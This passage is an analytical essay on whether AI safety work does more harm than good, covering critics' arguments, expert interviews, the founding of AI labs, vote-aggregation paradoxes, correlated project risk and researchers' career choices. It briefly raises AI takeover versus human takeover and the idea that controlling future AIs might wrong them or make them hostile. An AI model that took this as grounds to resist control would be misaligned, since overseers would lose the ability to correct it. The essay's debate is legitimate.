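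Safety work may also help a few people gain too much power. Schmied thinks a takeover by humans might be worse than a takeover by AI, and many safety measures make a human takeover relatively more likely. Wiblin pointed out that tighter control of AI makes it easier for a small group to take power. But spreading the technology widely makes it easier to misuse, a danger Schmied also lists. Karnofsky concluded that anything affecting policy is likely to push towards one of these dangers, and so has a nearly 50% chance of doing harm.

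Some of Schmied's worries fit neither camp. Future AIs might have interests of their own, in which case controlling them would wrong them. Trying to control them might also make them hostile, and the field could become less honest as it grows.

A list of harms can't show whether the harms outweigh the benefits. Anthony DiGiovanni went further in his replies to Schmied, arguing that people have thought of only a tiny and biased sample of their work's effects, so even a favourable balance among the known effects is poor evidence about the total. Schmied takes this argument seriously but is less persuaded by it. He told a LessWrong reader that people already knew every point on his list several years ago, which suggests that new ones are rare, but that the space of possible considerations is so vast that there are probably more. If DiGiovanni is right, critics also have reason to doubt their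 judgment that the field is harmful.

### What seventeen experts said in 2023 and early 2024

Both complaints were already common inside the field. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what mistakes the field had made. One of them, Adam Gleave, said that, judging by its track record, the AI safety community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world".

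Five of the 17 thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. Daniel Filan said that if people who were very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Jamie Bernardi thought OpenAI might have done good overall, because ChatGPT introduced the world to AI and got policymakers interested.

Other interviewees complained about the field's pursuit of power or about attempts to slow AI down. Richard Ngo thought the field was too inclined to seek power by raising a lot of money, trying to gain influence in companies and governments, and keeping information secret. He pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell this from ordinary ambition. Three people thought it was a mistake to campaign for a pause in AI development, and one supported a pause. Nora Belrose, one of the opponents, has argued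 that safety researchers could test their ideas only on weak models during a pause, that progress would be more abrupt afterward, and that some development would move to places with looser rules.

McLean counted only the people who raised a view, so the other 12 didn't necessarily approve of the three labs. The interviews also left out some of the labs' severest critics, because nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available, and everyone interviewed took the risk of catastrophe at least somewhat seriously.

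### Is the field to blame for the labs?

The most damaging charge is that the field helped create the companies its researchers worry about. According to McLean, safety was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it wasn't careful enough, and Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, has said that AI safety was a large part of his motivation.

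This charge came up in 2026 in an argument about training new researchers. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, Bergal (2026) urged more people to run courses, conferences, fellowships and student groups that bring newcomers into the field. She works on the team that funds this work at Coefficient Giving, which gave away more than $150 million in 2025. She argues that persuading an equally talented friend to spend a whole career on AI safety nearly doubles a person's lifetime impact.

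In a 2023 survey by Bergal's team, 60% of 329 people named something the team was funding among the four biggest influences on their careers. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites a similar figure and concludes that the field would have grown far less without such efforts. But the funder ran the survey, found some respondents through organisations it was funding, and included only people who were doing this kind of work or seemed likely to. The results suggest that training programmes bring people into the field, but they can't show how many others took the same courses and now help to build more powerful models.

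One reader asked how often that happens. Another replied with made-up numbers. If there were 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme sent 500 new people to each side, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 7:1, which the commenter considered much better.

The ratio does not account for AI arriving sooner. If progress is proportional to the number of capabilities researchers, 5% more of them would shorten a ten-year wait to about 9.5 years. In ten years, 1,000 safety researchers would do 10,000 years of work, but 1,500 would do about 14,300 in 9.5 years. The extra people would therefore more than make up for the lost time if their work is useful, which a further reply questioned. Methods that make today's models behave well may speed up AI without being good enough to control much more capable systems, and a critic could count the people who develop them as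 capabilities researchers.

The real numbers are much better than 500 to each side. MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors, found that 49% of its alumni were working on alignment or control, 29% on independent alignment research and 1.4% on capabilities. Someone from MATS, citing longer-term career data, gave a less favourable ratio of eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. The same person guessed that a programme would do as much good as harm if it produced one new safety researcher for every 100 new capabilities researchers, but said one for every 10 "isn't crazy". On either guess, MATS is doing far more good than harm.

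A critic can reject both the guess and the way MATS classifies jobs. Suppose one capabilities researcher undoes the work of one safety researcher, and half of the alumni MATS classifies as working on safety do work that mainly speeds up AI. Then five of every nine alumni do harm and four do good.

The labs themselves matter much more to this judgment than any class of trainees. One commenter wrote that if the foundings of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic count as results of this kind of recruitment, it "has probably been strongly net negative to date", but wasn't sure they should count. Another, citing Oliver Habryka, replied that anyone who blames recruitment for the labs should also credit it with the movement that warns about catastrophe. Without that movement, the second commenter thought, the world would have faced the same dangers with less awareness of them and little extra time to prepare.

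Whether the credit outweighs the blame depends on what would have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three labs do 100 units of harm and the wider movement does 40 units of good. If AI safety recruitment was responsible for 80% of the movement, it gets credit for 32 units, so it comes out ahead only if it was responsible for less than 32% of the labs' harm. In a passage that Remmelt quotes, Habryka says he would feel better about a world without the three labs, but is quite uncertain.

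Even a critic who blames the field for the founding of all three labs could support a training programme today. Cancelling a course now would not undo those foundings, and so many other people are investing in AI that a few more recruits will speed it up much less than the early ones did. One commenter distinguished programmes whose graduates are rewarded for building more powerful AI from those whose graduates are rewarded for helping others understand what is happening. Bergal also advises sceptics to judge each kind of programme separately.

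### Two votes out of three

Suppose a researcher learns that two of her three colleagues think the field is harmful. Ana thinks safety work speeds up AI and that faster AI is bad. Ben thinks safety work slows AI down and that faster AI is good. Cleo agrees with Ben that safety work slows AI down, but she thinks slower AI is good.

| | Effect of safety work on AI progress | Faster AI is | Safety work is |
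|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Speeds it up | Bad | Harmful |
| Ben | Slows it down | Good | Harmful |
| Cleo | Slows it down | Bad | Helpful |
| Majority | Slows it down | Bad | Harmful |

Two of the three think safety work slows AI down, and two think faster AI is bad. Anyone who accepts both majority opinions should conclude that safety work helps, but the majority says it is harmful.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid this while meeting three conditions. The rule must work for whatever consistent opinions the members hold, treat all members alike, and settle every claim in the same way from the members' opinions on that claim alone. The proof covers groups that need a complete and consistent set of opinions on several connected claims, such as two premises and the conclusion that requires both. To be consistent, such a group must give something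 up, for example by voting only on the premises and working out the conclusion from them.

The same problem arises with credences. Suppose each colleague gives 0.9 to the premises she accepts and 0.1 to those she rejects, and treats the two questions as independent. Safety work is harmful if it speeds up AI and speed is bad, or if it slows AI down and speed is good. Ana's credence in harm is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Ben's is also 0.82, and Cleo's is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Their average credence in harm is 0.61.

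If the researcher averages the premises instead, the group gives 0.37 to the claim that safety work speeds up AI and 0.63 to the claim that faster AI is bad. The credence in harm is then 0.37 × 0.63 + 0.63 × 0.37, or about 0.46. The conflict is slightly worse with the geometric mean of odds, which gives 0.62 when applied to the verdicts and 0.44 when applied to the premises.

Averaging the verdicts assumes that one of the three colleagues is right about everything and that nobody knows which. Averaging the premises allows Ana to be right that speed is bad while Ben is right that safety work slows AI down, which seems more sensible here because the two questions call for different knowledge. Engineers and economists may be able to estimate how much a safety method speeds up AI, but that doesn't make them good judges of whether the world would benefit from more time. The researcher could therefore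 give different colleagues more weight on different premises, which she can't do if she only has their verdicts. But if people's answers to the two questions tend to be wrong together, for example because they are generally optimistic about technology, the average of the premises is misleading too.

Ana and Ben also want different changes. Ana might support a campaign for a pause, which Ben would see as the worst thing the field does. If the researcher responded to their shared verdict by leaving interpretability research to join the campaign, Ana would be pleased and Ben would be more worried.

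Real critics can disagree about more than two premises. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* rejects the assumption that earlier AI must be more dangerous. If the world keeps building more computers, an AI invented later could suddenly use all of them, so in some situations shorter timelines make humanity safer. Someone who believed this could agree with Ana that safety work speeds up AI and still think the work does good. Other critics object mainly to false reassurance or concentrated power, and could think the field harmful even if it had no effect on the speed of AI development.

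### Ten thousand projects

Wiblin doubted that safety work as a whole could be as uncertain as a single project. He asked Karnofsky to imagine twice as many people working on every kind of safety research and on governance, and said that giving this only a 51% chance of making things better seemed harsh. Karnofsky agreed that the chance would probably be higher, because noise falls as the sample grows.

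His reasoning works well for independent projects. If 10,000 projects of equal size each have a 51% chance of helping, and otherwise do harm, the chance that more of them help than harm is about 98%. But that chance falls quickly if the projects tend to succeed or fail together.

| Correlation between any two projects | Chance that most projects help |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98% |
| 0.001 | 73% |
| 0.01 | 58% |

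A correlation of 0.01 is tiny, and nobody looking at two projects would notice it. But across 10,000 projects it means that the share that help will typically be about five percentage points above or below 51%, depending on facts that affect them all. By the formula for counting critics who have read the same essay, the 10,000 projects are worth only 99 independent ones. Adding more projects hardly changes this, because at that correlation they can never be worth more than 100. (The calculation assumes that the shared swings follow a bell curve.)

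Critics of the whole field allege this kind of shared error. If Ana is right, interpretability, safety tests, training programmes and research on human feedback have all sped up something dangerous, and doubling them would speed it up further. If Ben is right, they have all helped to delay something good.

Karnofsky also mentioned that some projects might be anticorrelated, so that one tends to help when another harms. For example, one group might work on putting AI under central control while another works on spreading power more widely. Such pairs can cancel some of the risk, but the average correlation across all pairs can't be far below zero. With 10,000 projects, it can be as high as 1 but no lower than about −0.0001, because the variance of their total effect can't be negative.

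Karnofsky claimed only that doubling everything would probably be better than 51/49, and 58% is better than that. Wiblin's more hopeful summary, that the effort helps on average "with reasonably high confidence", holds only if the projects are nearly independent and similar in size. With 10,000 independent projects, each with a 51% chance of helping, about 5,100 would help and 4,900 would harm, a surplus of 200. If helping to found one AI company did as much harm as 200 ordinary harmful projects, it would cancel that surplus.

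### Quitting, changing agenda or working on the harm

A researcher who comes to think that the field has done more harm than good still needs to know which work caused the harm. Suppose helping to start the labs counts for −130 and everything else for +30, so the field's total is −100. If she tests models at a university, her work is part of the +30, and quitting would make the total worse. But if the harm came from publishing methods that companies use to build better products, and she publishes such methods, the criticism of the field also applies to her work.

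The case for quitting is strongest for safety jobs at the labs. Remmelt complained to 80,000 Hours about its job board, which advertised positions at these companies, including some that had little to do with safety. Benjamin Hilton replied for 80,000 Hours that working at a lab can be the best career step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. His colleague Conor Barnes said they had removed an advertisement for a prompt engineer and restored some missing links to an article about the pros and cons of working at a lab.

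On the LessWrong copy of *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, one reader objected that if a careful person refuses a safety research job, a less careful one will take it, and the company will look just as responsible to the public while having fewer worried people inside it. Remmelt thinks this is the wrong way to look at it because refusing a job, like protesting, works better when many people do it. He would like a whole community to say openly that the labs have not kept their side of the bargain.

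Invented numbers show how the two arguments compare. Suppose a safety job at a lab does 1 unit of harm by making the lab look responsible, and a careful person in that job does 0.5 units of good. If she refuses and her replacement does only 0.3 units of good, the world is 0.2 units worse off. But if her refusal makes a boycott succeed and leaves 100 such jobs empty, the world is 50 units better off. She should refuse if she thinks the chance of that is more than about 1 in 250. The chance is probably smaller for one little-known researcher, but may well be larger for an organisation that advises thousands of job-seekers. An incomplete boycott also makes each remaining job more valuable. A commenter on *Talent needs in technical AI safety* argued that the fewer safety-minded people want to work at OpenAI, the stronger the case for any one of them to go.

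Derek Shiller, replying to Remmelt, gave reasons to stay at a lab even in a role with no real influence. Someone inside can see what is going on, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch, and leave written warnings that might matter later. They can also blow the whistle if the company behaves recklessly. Remmelt said that whistleblowing was the crux for him, and that he would have more hope if some employees did it. He advises anyone considering it to consult a lawyer in person first.

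A researcher who thinks the harm comes from one kind of work has reason to change agenda, but the right change depends on which critic convinced her. If Ana did, she might move from technical research to campaigning for regulation. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, reports that his organisation, ControlAI, briefed more than 150 lawmakers in Britain in little more than a year, and that 112 had supported its campaign on binding regulation and extinction risk. He says the people who warned him about downside risks were wrong. The figures show that lawmakers will listen, but not whether the laws they pass will do good. If Ben convinced her, campaigning for regulation would be the worst possible move, and she might do better to develop safety methods that let useful systems reach people sooner.

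She could also stay in the field and work on the alleged harm. If she is worried about capability externalities, she could trace which safety papers product teams have used and help other researchers decide what to publish. If she is worried about safety-washing, she could check companies' claims about their own models. The critics' charges will remain guesses until someone does this work, which is useful whether the charges turn out to be true or false.

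The worry about concentrated power is harder to work on. Wiblin suggested looking for policies that reduce the risk of an AI takeover without making it much easier for a small group to seize control, or preparing policies that push in both directions so that governments can choose later. Karnofsky doubted the second idea was safe. A company that keeps its options open will make the later choice itself, but someone who gives a government a new power can't know who will be in office when it is used.
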